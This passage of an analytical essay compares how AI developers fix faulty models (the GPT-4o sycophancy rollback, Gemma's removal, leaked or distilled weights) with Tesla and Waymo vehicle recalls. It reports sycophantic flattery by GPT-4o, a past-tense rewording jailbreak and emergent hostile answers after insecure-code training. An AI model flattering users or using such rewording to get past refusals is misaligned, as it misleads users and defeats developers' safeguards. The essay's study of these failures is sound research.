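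Adler returned to the subject in May 2025 in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, where he questioned whether a sycophancy test would have given OpenAI a clear answer. He then tested the chatbot himself. The article's full title, as listed in the *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory*, describes the results as "extremely weird".

The clearest comparison comes from OpenAI's own figures, which cover GPT-4o and GPT-5 but not HH. In an offline sycophancy test where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 14.5, the standard GPT-5 model 5.2 and its slower "thinking" version 4, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paid users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

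These are a developer's measurements of its own products, and the GPT-4o baseline may have changed since the rollback. They still suggest that GPT-4o remained quite sycophantic. Together with Altman's admission and the employees' accounts, they are good evidence that the restored version still had the fault, though they do not show how much better it was than HH.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

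OpenAI's two statements contain a long list of intended changes. The main ones were to:

- treat behavior problems, including deception and an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve the other offline and A/B tests, including those of whether models follow the Model Spec;
- give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try an update first in an "alpha" phase;
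- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- revise training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and give users' long-term satisfaction more weight than their immediate reactions;
- let users choose between several default personalities.

Outsiders can see that OpenAI kept some of these promises. The GPT-5 scores show that it had begun testing new models for sycophancy by August 2025. By November, users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

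OpenAI also developed a more realistic offline test, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The test takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated systems then check the new answers for unwanted behavior. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 this way. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded in advance how often it expected 20 kinds of unwanted behavior to occur. Across the releases studied, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst were off by far more.

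This method addresses one of the weaknesses behind the April failure because it shows how a model answers ordinary users, not just how it answers questions written to test a known risk. It can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, but HH's flattery was far more common. However, OpenAI does not mention sycophancy among its examples, and the systems that review the answers still have to recognize flattery as a fault. The method also simulates only one answer at a time, so it could miss a model that becomes more agreeable over a long conversation.

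The promise to block releases over behavior is harder to verify, because the public may never hear about an update that a company holds back. OpenAI says the simulations have informed its release decisions, but it doesn't say they have stopped a release.

Commercial pressure also continued to favor a more agreeable chatbot. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. On October 14, 2025, according to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman announced a coming version of ChatGPT that could bring back more of what people had liked about GPT-4o. He presented this as optional. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that same month that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the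 end of the year. A/B tests that favored return visits had helped get HH released in April, and OpenAI still had a strong incentive to heed such tests.

Independent tests from September 2026 suggest that sycophancy is less of a problem in OpenAI's models than in most competitors' models, but that OpenAI has not eliminated it. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave sycophantic answers in 27.4% of test cases. Rates for the eight models tested ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

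A system prompt to prioritize accuracy reduced Astra's rate to 3.1%. This makes it plausible that OpenAI's Sunday night edit helped considerably. However, newer models may follow such instructions better than GPT-4o did, and Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that prompting did little against some kinds of sycophancy. The accuracy prompt also made the models colder. Astra's failure rate on the coldness tests rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and about half of the new failures across all eight models were severe.

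## How many affected copies a fix reaches

OpenAI needed about a day to move ChatGPT's users off the faulty version of GPT-4o. Tesla began sending out the fix for its Autopilot recall in December 2023, and two years later about 1% of the affected cars still lacked it. That is an excellent completion rate for a car recall, but both companies had unusually direct access to the copies they wanted to change. A developer that lets customers run its model on their own machines, or publishes the weights, may be unable to reach most of the copies or even count them.

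### Tesla's Autopilot recall, quarter by quarter

The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla sold in the United States by then. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives Tesla's counts for eight quarters, which can be used to calculate the completion rates.

| Quarter | Cars remedied | Completion rate | Cars left |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
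| April–June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| July–September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| October–December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| January–March 2025 | 1,998,849 | 98.4% | 32,371 |
| April–June 2025 | 2,002,587 | 98.6% | 28,633 |
| July–September 2025 | 2,005,634 | 98.7% | 25,586 |
| October–December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Tesla reported no cars to subtract from the total, so the latest rate is

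$$\frac{2{,}007{,}492}{2{,}031{,}220 - 0} \times 100 = 98.8\%$$

In the fifth quarter Tesla stood at 98.4%, against the 61% baseline for the major makers.

The update still spread slowly for one delivered over the air. At the end of March 2024, more than three months after Tesla declared the recall, one car in ten had not installed it. Installations had slowed to 1,858 cars in the last quarter of 2025, and at that pace the remaining 23,728 would take over three years.

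Tesla did not explain in its reports why those cars still lack the fix, but many of them may no longer be on the road. It reported no scrapped, stolen or exported cars and no undeliverable letters among two million cars in two years, which is hard to believe. Toyota recalled 591,377 vehicles over failing instrument panels and, after two quarters, reported 6,768 scrapped, stolen or exported and 1,230 more unreachable, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V595* (2026). If Tesla's cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported at Toyota's rate of about 1.1%, they would number some 23,200, almost the whole shortfall.

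The close match is partly luck, because the two recalls cover cars of different ages and some of Tesla's lost cars probably installed the update before they were crushed or shipped abroad. But the comparison still suggests that the rate among cars still in use is higher than 98.8%.

Other cars exist but can't receive the update, or their owners haven't allowed it. A car with a flat battery can't download anything. Tesla built its early Model S cars with 3G modems, and AT&T shut down its 3G network in 2022, so cars without a newer modem depend on Wi-Fi. Some installations fail and need a service visit, and some owners dismiss the prompt. NHTSA describes similar gaps in ordinary recalls, including inoperable cars on private land and cars destroyed without the paperwork being filed. In the Takata recalls, up to 30% of the vehicles were classed as "unreachable" because of such untracked vehicles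 and other losses.

These are Tesla's own figures, but they are probably more accurate than most manufacturers' counts because each car sends its software version to the company. A conventional count depends on dealers' repair records. Tesla's figures measure only whether a car has the new software.

### What other over-the-air recalls show

NHTSA does not publish a completion rate for over-the-air recalls as a group. The best substitute is its *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, which covers recalls for which manufacturers filed their eighth quarterly report in 2025. It includes twelve Tesla recalls, not counting the Autopilot recall. The list doesn't give the remedies, but Tesla fixed the five largest with software, and the next two needed hands-on inspection.

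| Fault in the Tesla recall | Cars | Remedy | Rate after eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows might not reverse when they pinch someone | 1,096,762 | Software | 99.3% |
| Full Self-Driving Beta could break traffic rules | 362,758 | Software | 96.5% |
| Tail lights might not come on | 321,628 | Software | 98.3% |
| No warning of low brake fluid | 54,676 | Software | 99.1% |
| Passenger air bag might deploy wrongly | 29,348 | Software | 99.7% |
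| Seat belts might not be properly attached | 15,869 | Inspection and repair | 87.4% |
| Loose bolts in the second-row seats | 3,470 | Inspection and repair | 74.3% |

NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls, because vehicle ages differ and only some campaigns run short of parts. The warning is fair, but avoiding parts shortages is one of the real advantages of software. Comparing recalls by the same company also removes some of the other differences. These owners all bought from Tesla and deal with the same service centers, but after two years they still had not had a quarter of the loose seat bolts checked.

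A Volvo recall of 27,457 cars, which NHTSA counts among the over-the-air recalls of 2023, had a completion rate similar to Tesla's, at 99.5%. These figures give some support to what NHTSA officials told GAO, that such recalls have very high completion rates.

They come almost entirely from one company, however, and that company is becoming less typical. NHTSA counts the vehicles in recalls that makers remedied wholly or partly over the air:

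| Year of recall | Vehicles in over-the-air recalls | Share of all recalled vehicles | Tesla's part of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,964,505 | 7% | 1% |
| 2022 | 5,226,126 | 17% | 72% |
| 2023 | 2,681,425 | 8% | 96% |
| 2024 | 6,789,628 | 23% | 75% |
| 2025 | 4,404,887 | 15% | 15% |

Tesla designed its cars around remote updates and has no franchised dealers. Ford, which accounted for more than half of the 2025 total, has a large dealer network, and its customers have less experience updating a car. Its 2025 recalls will not reach their eighth quarterly report until 2027 or later. Until then, nobody outside the companies can say whether 98% is normal for over-the-air recalls or only for Tesla's. NHTSA seems to want to monitor over-the-air recalls closely. Its analysis of completion rates puts all of them in the "high risk" group, along with recalls involving air bags and school buses.

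China's official statistics have the same gap, since they count the cars that makers recalled but don't include how many installed the software. The market regulator counted 19 over-the-air recalls in 2024, covering 4.068 million of the 11.237 million vehicles recalled that year, according to Huanqiu's *去年全国召回1123.7万辆汽车,新能源汽车占40%*. That is 36%, well above the American share. GMT8 Press' *State Administration for Market Regulation* (2026) reports 13 over-the-air recalls in 2025, covering 1.756 million vehicles, or 25.7% of the total. They made up only 7% of that year's recalls, so the typical over-the-air recall is large.

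Software is sometimes only part of the remedy. News18a, a Chinese car news site, describes a recall of more than four million vehicles, nearly three million of them Teslas, over emergency door handles that are hard to find or use. Depending on the car, Tesla's remedy includes an update that lowers the windows after a crash, another that improves the monitoring of drivers' attention, and a label for the door handle. Tesla can send the updates overnight, but someone has to attach the label to the car.

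### Cars, fleets and default versions

The maker of a privately owned car shares control with the owner. It can offer an update, remind the owner about it, and see which version the car has whenever the car connects. Reminders shown in the car are hard to miss. In a typical example from NHTSA, a recall notice appears when the car starts and returns every seven days until the owner dismisses it, then resumes if the recall is still open after 90 days. US law goes no further than reminders, but in Germany an owner who ignores a recall can lose the car's registration.

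A robotaxi company that operates its own fleet can keep each car off the road until it is running the new software. Waymo reported that every vehicle in its school bus recall had the fix.

A developer has even more control over the default version of a hosted model. The developer can see which version answers each request, so it can measure completion as the share of requests that go to the new version and track that share to 100%. OpenAI's rollback reached free users before paying ones, but no ChatGPT user could have kept the withdrawn version, HH, by declining an update.

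### Pinned versions and customers' own variants

Businesses that build software on a hosted model often want it to stay the same, so they ask for a pinned version. A company may have spent weeks checking that a model fills in its insurance forms correctly, and even an improved version could break the software that reads the forms.

Customers who had pinned GPT-4o's November 2024 version would not have been affected by the flattering update of April 2025 or by its withdrawal. But pinning would also have blocked a fix: if the fault had been in the November version, OpenAI could have corrected the default in ChatGPT without fixing these customers' products.

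The developer knows which accounts send requests to the old version and how many they send, so it can notify those customers and track their move off it. Most carmakers have less information than this. The developer can also retire the version, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is reasonable for a routine replacement but a long time to leave a dangerous fault in place. A shorter deadline is technically possible, but it would break the product of every customer that hadn't finished testing the replacement by then.

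A developer could also put corrected weights behind the pinned name without telling customers. They would be right to object, because they chose that name so that the model would not change. A classifier is usually better, because the developer can put the same one in front of every version it hosts, including pinned ones.

Variants that customers have trained themselves are harder to fix. In fine-tuning, a customer gives the developer some examples of its own, perhaps a few thousand past replies from its help desk, and the developer trains the model further on them. A common method leaves the original weights alone and stores only the change:

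$$W_{\text{customer}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta$$

$W_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's weights, and $\Delta$ is the change to those weights from training on the customer's examples. $\Delta$ takes up far less space than $W_{\text{base}}$, so one server can hold the base model and many customers' adjustments.

If the developer then repairs the base model, it could add the old $\Delta$ to the new weights, but $\Delta$ was calculated for the old ones, and nobody has tested the combination. The safe course is to fine-tune the repaired model again for each customer, who then has to check the result. OpenAI's customers had to do this, with about six months to prepare, when the company shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, because every variant built on them stopped working too. The developer can switch off all the variants at once but has to retrain each one separately, and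 it seldom knows enough about a customer's business to judge whether a retrained variant still does its job.

### Other companies' servers

Many businesses use a hosted model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which runs its own copies under a contract with the developer. To fix those copies, the developer supplies new weights or asks the cloud company to take down the old ones, and the cloud company makes the change on its own timetable. Microsoft, for instance, publishes separate retirement dates for the OpenAI models it hosts. When Claude Fable 5 returned after its suspension in June 2026, it did not reappear on every cloud at the same time.

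The developer also sees less of how its model behaves on a cloud company's service. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its model-hosting service, that model developers have no access to the accounts where their models run, or to customers' prompts and the answers. Customers value that privacy, but it means a developer may have to rely on the cloud company or on complaints to learn that a fault is appearing there.

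Some customers want the model on machines in their own building. Since August 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models this way, including on systems with no internet connection, which appeal to defense ministries and banks. The customer's own staff have to bring each new version to such a system and install it, and the supplier cannot see which version is running unless the customer reveals it. This is close to a workshop recall, but the supplier has the big advantage of knowing its customers, because each of them signed a contract. It could reach them all with a few hundred phone calls. The supplier can also issue a license that expires, so that the software stops unless the customer renews it, but an expiry date six months away does not help much with an urgent defect.

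### Gemma and the limits of removing a model

Gemma is a family of small models whose weights Google publishes for anyone to download. On October 30, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against her and supplied links that did not support it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try the company's models.

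Google said on X that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions on the site, a use it had never intended. It added that developers could still reach the model through the API. Gemma's weights also stayed on the download sites Hugging Face and Kaggle.

The removal closed one of at least three ways to use the same model. Visitors to AI Studio lost access immediately, but programmers who used the API and everyone who had downloaded the weights kept it, and their copies were no less likely than before to invent an allegation. Restricting the website made some sense, because casual users were most likely to take Gemma for a reference work there. But the removal left almost all of the product in circulation, which made it a very limited recall. Google had announced in August that Gemma models had been downloaded more than 200 million times.

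Google could have taken down Gemma's weights as well. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew the WizardLM-2 models about a day after publishing the first weights because they had forgotten to test the models for toxic answers. By then other people had copies, which they uploaded again, as the license allowed. Gemma's weights had been public for much longer, so a takedown would probably have come too late for them too.

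Publishing a corrected version of a model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. A downloaded model is a set of files, and the program that runs it keeps reading those files from the disk until somebody replaces them.

By overwriting a model's old files, a developer could update some users' copies without their doing anything. Hugging Face's widely used software library checks online for changed files when it loads a model by name, and downloads any it finds. But developers normally publish a new version under a new name, as Google did with Gemma 1.1. Careful users also set the library to use one revision, for the same reason that businesses pin hosted models, and many machines run offline.

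Even a user who wants the fix may have to wait for someone else. Many people run compressed versions, in which volunteers have rounded the weights so that the model fits on a laptop, and others run variants fine-tuned by third parties. By May 2025 there were more than 70,000 Gemma variants on Hugging Face alone. Google can repair its own release, but whoever made each variant has to repair it separately, and some of those people will have lost interest.

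Nobody could calculate a completion rate for such a fix, because Google doesn't know how many copies of Gemma exist, which of them are in use, or which version they are. The figure of 200 million downloads doesn't measure the number of copies. An automated test that downloads the model every night adds hundreds to the count in a year, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one.

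The license terms for the Gemma models of the time reserved Google's right to restrict improper use "remotely or otherwise", but the weights contain no mechanism for restricting use remotely. To enforce that right, Google would have had to find the user and go to court.

The developer of an open model can still get a fix to many users, because many people use these models through hosting companies or popular apps, which can switch all their customers to a corrected version. If a few dozen of these firms agree, the fix may reach a large share of everyday use. It won't reach users who prefer the faulty version, and those users matter most when the fault is a dangerous ability.

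### Weights that leave without permission

A developer can lose control of model weights it never published. In January 2024, a compressed copy of an unreleased model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. On the download page, he suggested that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he could do little else that would help.

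Mistral was relaxed because the model was old. Losing the weights of a more capable model would be more serious, and developers now guard against it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened protection of the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, such a limit gives the company time to notice a theft. If they fill 500 gigabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them would take nearly six days. Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop the most capable state-backed attackers.

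A thief who copies the model doesn't get the system prompt, the classifiers or the account checks, which stay on the developer's servers. The developer may not know the copy exists. If it finds out, it can warn people and help the police, but it can't send the thief a patch, and the thief probably wouldn't install one.

Even when a model's weights are well guarded, developers can train another model on its answers so that the new model learns to answer like the original. This is called distillation, and companies often do it openly with their own models. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most generated with its R1 model, to train six smaller models built on weights that Alibaba and Meta had published. The small models became much better at mathematics and programming.

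The same method works on someone else's hosted model, since anyone with an account can collect its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek a year earlier. Both companies were accusing competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the records they relied on. The accusations do not establish how much of any rival model's ability came from Claude or ChatGPT, but they suggest that developers see large-scale copying of answers as a practical problem.

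A student model trained on another model's answers has its own weights, so it isn't a copy in the way a downloaded Gemma is, but it can still inherit a fault. If the first model flatters users, the student will probably learn to flatter too. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can pass on even through data that seems unrelated to it. They made a model favor owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists, which then also favored owls. This worked only when both models had started from the same or closely matched weights, so it matters less when a company trains its own model on a competitor's answers. In that case, a fault has to be visible in the answers to pass on, as flattery is.

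The developer of the original model can see the suspicious requests, close the accounts and stop further copying, but it cannot inspect or change a model already trained on the original's answers. If OpenAI had found that a competitor had trained a model on HH's answers during those few days in April 2025, the rollback would have cut off further flattering answers, but repairing the competitor's model would have been up to the competitor.

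## Whether the fix cures the defect

Nearly 99% of the cars in Tesla's Autopilot recall have the new software, and every car in Waymo's school bus recall had its fix before Waymo filed the recall report. In both cases, cars with the fix kept having the kind of incident it was meant to prevent. NHTSA then opened recall queries, its investigations into whether a recall's remedy or scope was adequate.

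### Tesla's recall over driver misuse

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer switched on.

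Investigators analyzed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved driver misuse. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and gave drivers confidence by doing a lot of the driving, but had weak checks on their attention.

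Tesla met the agency several times between October 16 and December 4, 2023, to discuss the agency's findings and the software changes Tesla proposed in response. On December 5 it decided on a voluntary recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). Tesla filed the report a week later and described the defect as Autosteer controls that, in certain circumstances, "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also listed nine warranty claims that might be related.

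So the company that wrote the remedy disputed the diagnosis. Its update added checks and alerts to the existing ones. It still let drivers use Autosteer away from the controlled-access highways for which Tesla says it designed the feature. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the update into five parts:

| Problem | What the update changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that Autosteer is off while cruise control is still on | Added an optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull; steering by hand then switches off both features |
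| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Made attention checks stricter near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Increased monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | Suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutoffs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are too small or too low on the screen | Enlarged the text and moved it up (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

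### Why NHTSA reopened the question

NHTSA closed its original investigation on April 25, 2024, because Tesla had recalled the cars. It opened the recall query, RQ24009, the same day (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the remedy installed. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental Autosteer shutoff, so all three types of crash were still happening after the update. These crashes don't show whether the update made such crashes less frequent, because NHTSA did not say how far the remedied cars had driven on Autopilot. Twenty crashes would be a great improvement if the old software would have led to 60 over the same distance.

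NHTSA tested the remedy more directly by comparing the warnings before and after it. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the warnings began. The results were preliminary and applied to only one condition, but better warnings were a large part of what Tesla had promised.

The single-pull setting was the part of the update meant to address the accidental shutoffs behind 111 of the earlier crashes. On cars already on the road, it was off by default, and owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on. A car still counted as remedied if its owner never opened that menu. Owners who turned the setting on could switch it off again, even while driving.

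NHTSA was also concerned about whether the remedy would last. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the attention checks that follow activation. Unlike a mechanic's repair, such as a new brake hose, a software remedy can be retuned remotely at any time, even after the regulator has tested it. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why these weren't part of the recall. These updates also make the recall's effect harder to measure, since a later fall in crashes might be due to them.

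Tesla delivered the update to nine cars in ten within about three and a half months. It had until July 1, 2024, to answer 17 groups of questions from NHTSA. As of November 2026, more than two and a half years after the query opened, NHTSA does not appear to have announced whether the update works.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis often stopped but then drove on too early.

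Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between two parts of the cars' software. The cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. Waymo says this feature had caused no such trouble before a software release dated August 20, 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive off to clear the path.

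In Atlanta on September 22, a Waymo car on a side street stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and on October 30 a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. The new software prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way.

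Waymo decided on December 2 to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on December 10. It reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14.

Waymo had found a specific cause in a specific release and corrected it on every car, but the violations continued. In Austin, where all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras, the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. The latest four violations came after that test, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

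*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the January 12 case. The car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software conflict that Waymo had repaired apparently played no part in this, but the failure would have looked the same to anyone at the bus stop.

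Waymo's cars probably passed school buses for other reasons before the recall too. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had issued 20 by December 1, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city "since May". If any of them dates from May, the August release can't have caused it. Waymo may well have cured the defect it described without removing every cause of the violations.

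Austin's numbers also allow a rough check of how much the update helped. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week during the school year up to November 20. They committed four between December 1 and January 12, which included roughly four school weeks if the winter break lasted two. At the old rate, about six would be expected in that time, with a more than one-in-four chance of four or fewer. These figures therefore fit a modest improvement or none. They don't support the company's statement in early December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

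### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into the school bus remedy because "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo finished installing it, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than in Waymo's filing, possibly because Waymo has since retired some cars.

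Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because a majority of incidents can come after a fix even if they have become rarer. Most of the fleet had the faulty release for only about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards.

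Waymo's claim is also fairly good evidence. At the old rate, Austin alone would have issued some 30 citations in the about 20 school weeks between the start of April and the query, so zero is very unlikely to be luck. However, a citation requires a camera and a police officer who reviews the video. Waymo also paused its service in Texas and Georgia in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Few of its cars may therefore have been near the buses in Austin and Atlanta for part of the period.

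Waymo's cars have probably become much better around school buses. But all of them already had the recall remedy when the December and January violations happened, so much of the improvement probably came from later changes.

Waymo's freeway recall followed a similar course. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving, improved how its cars respond to closures, and then lifted the restriction. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software that recognizes construction zones better and slows the cars down in them. Every driverless vehicle had the new software by June 29, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

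In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the incidents had recurred after corrective action. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy. Two rounds of fixes had reached the whole fleet, but neither covered enough of the ways a road crew can close a lane.

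### Why learned behavior is hard to repair

In the Honda steering fault, by contrast, the software could attempt to divide by zero. An engineer can find the line that does the division, add a check for zero without changing the rest of the program, and confirm that the program now handles that case.

A trained model has no single faulty line of code to correct. Its behavior results from billions of weights acting together, and the same weights contribute to many behaviors. A fault such as flattery is a tendency that appears across situations, more strongly in some than others. A model might be frank about spreadsheets and still praise a user's plan to stop taking medication. To repair such a fault, developers usually train the model on examples of better answers and hope it learns the general lesson.

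A model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes learns a narrower rule than its developer intended. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reworded such requests in the past tense, so that a question about how to make a weapon became a question about how people used to make it. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests, but to 88% when they tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each. A developer who tested only direct requests would have thought the problem almost solved.

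They also found that a little extra training on past-tense requests largely closed the gap in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. So these faults can be repaired once someone finds them. But tests can cover only some of the situations in which a model will be used, and a developer is likely to test the ones it had in mind when it wrote the fix.

Retraining can also change behavior that the developer didn't mean to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had chosen bad training data on purpose, and a well-meant repair is unlikely to go that wrong. But because side effects are possible, a developer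 has to rerun all its tests after a repair, including those for faults it fixed long ago.

It is unclear how much of Waymo's trouble this explains. Waymo did not say whether the prediction method it changed in August 2025 was a trained network, and the correction it described sounds like a change to an explicit order of priorities. A large system with no learned components can also be hard to repair, because changing one part can break another that used to work. Tesla's fix had to change how drivers behaved, and larger text on a screen may have little effect on a driver who has come to trust the car.

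Developers can constrain a learned system with a fixed rule, such as never moving while a school bus has its stop arm out. Such a rule is easier to check than a learned behavior, but it works only if the system recognizes the situation. On January 12, the car had to send a query to determine whether there was a school bus with active signals.

### When the old version is the remedy

A rollback avoids the risks of retraining because it restores a version that people have already used and whose faults the developer has had time to learn about. It also brings back those faults, such as the sycophancy in the restored version of GPT-4o.

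A rollback also needs a good version to return to. Tesla had none, since the defect it reported affected every earlier version of Autosteer. Waymo might have had one, because by its own account its cars had not moved off early in this way before the August 2025 release. Returning to the previous release would then have removed that fault. But if the Atlanta cases did begin in May, cars running older software were also passing school buses. A rollback is good evidence that a newly introduced fault is gone, but little evidence of how safe the product was before.

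### What would show a cure

Judging whether a fix has worked requires first defining the failure, preferably by what happens on the road and not by its suspected cause, because a car that passes a stopped school bus endangers children whatever the cause. The January 12 incident counts if the failure is "the car passes a school bus that has its stop arm out", but not if it is "the car moves off because it thinks it is blocking the bus".

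The next measure is the rate of failure before and after the fix, which requires counting opportunities to fail as well as failures. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for any estimate Tesla had made of how much each part of the update would reduce crashes. Over-the-air updates spread slowly, which helps the comparison because cars with the old and new software drive in the same weeks and the same weather. The comparison isn't perfect, as people who update late may also drive differently. For Waymo, the best measure of opportunity would be encounters with stopped school buses rather than miles, because most of the roughly two million miles its cars were driving each week in October 2025 didn't involve a school bus.

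There also have to be enough trials. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. It runs a test and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of $n$ encounters in a row without a failure would be $0.999^n$. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that this chance is no more than 5%:

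$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

As a rule of thumb, the number of fault-free trials needed is three divided by the claimed failure rate. For a claimed rate of one failure in 1,000 trials, that is 3,000 trials, or about 4,740 if the car fails once during the test.

The parking lot test in Austin lasted four hours and involved two Waymo cars. If each car had met a bus every two minutes, there would have been 240 encounters, and a perfect score would have supported a failure rate of no more than about one in 80. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that the trials resemble real driving. Seven buses in a parking lot can't reproduce a bus half hidden behind a truck, or low sun behind the flashing lights. Violations continued after the test, which is unsurprising however well the cars did in it.

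The developer of a hosted model can collect 2,995 trials in seconds from its users' requests, but recognizing the failures is harder. A camera on a bus gives a fairly clear record of a violation, while two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was flattering or merely kind. Random samples are also a poor test of a safeguard that people are trying to defeat, such as the new classifier for Claude Fable 5. Attackers look for the one wording in 1,000 that works and then use it repeatedly, so the developer needs testers who search for such wordings too.

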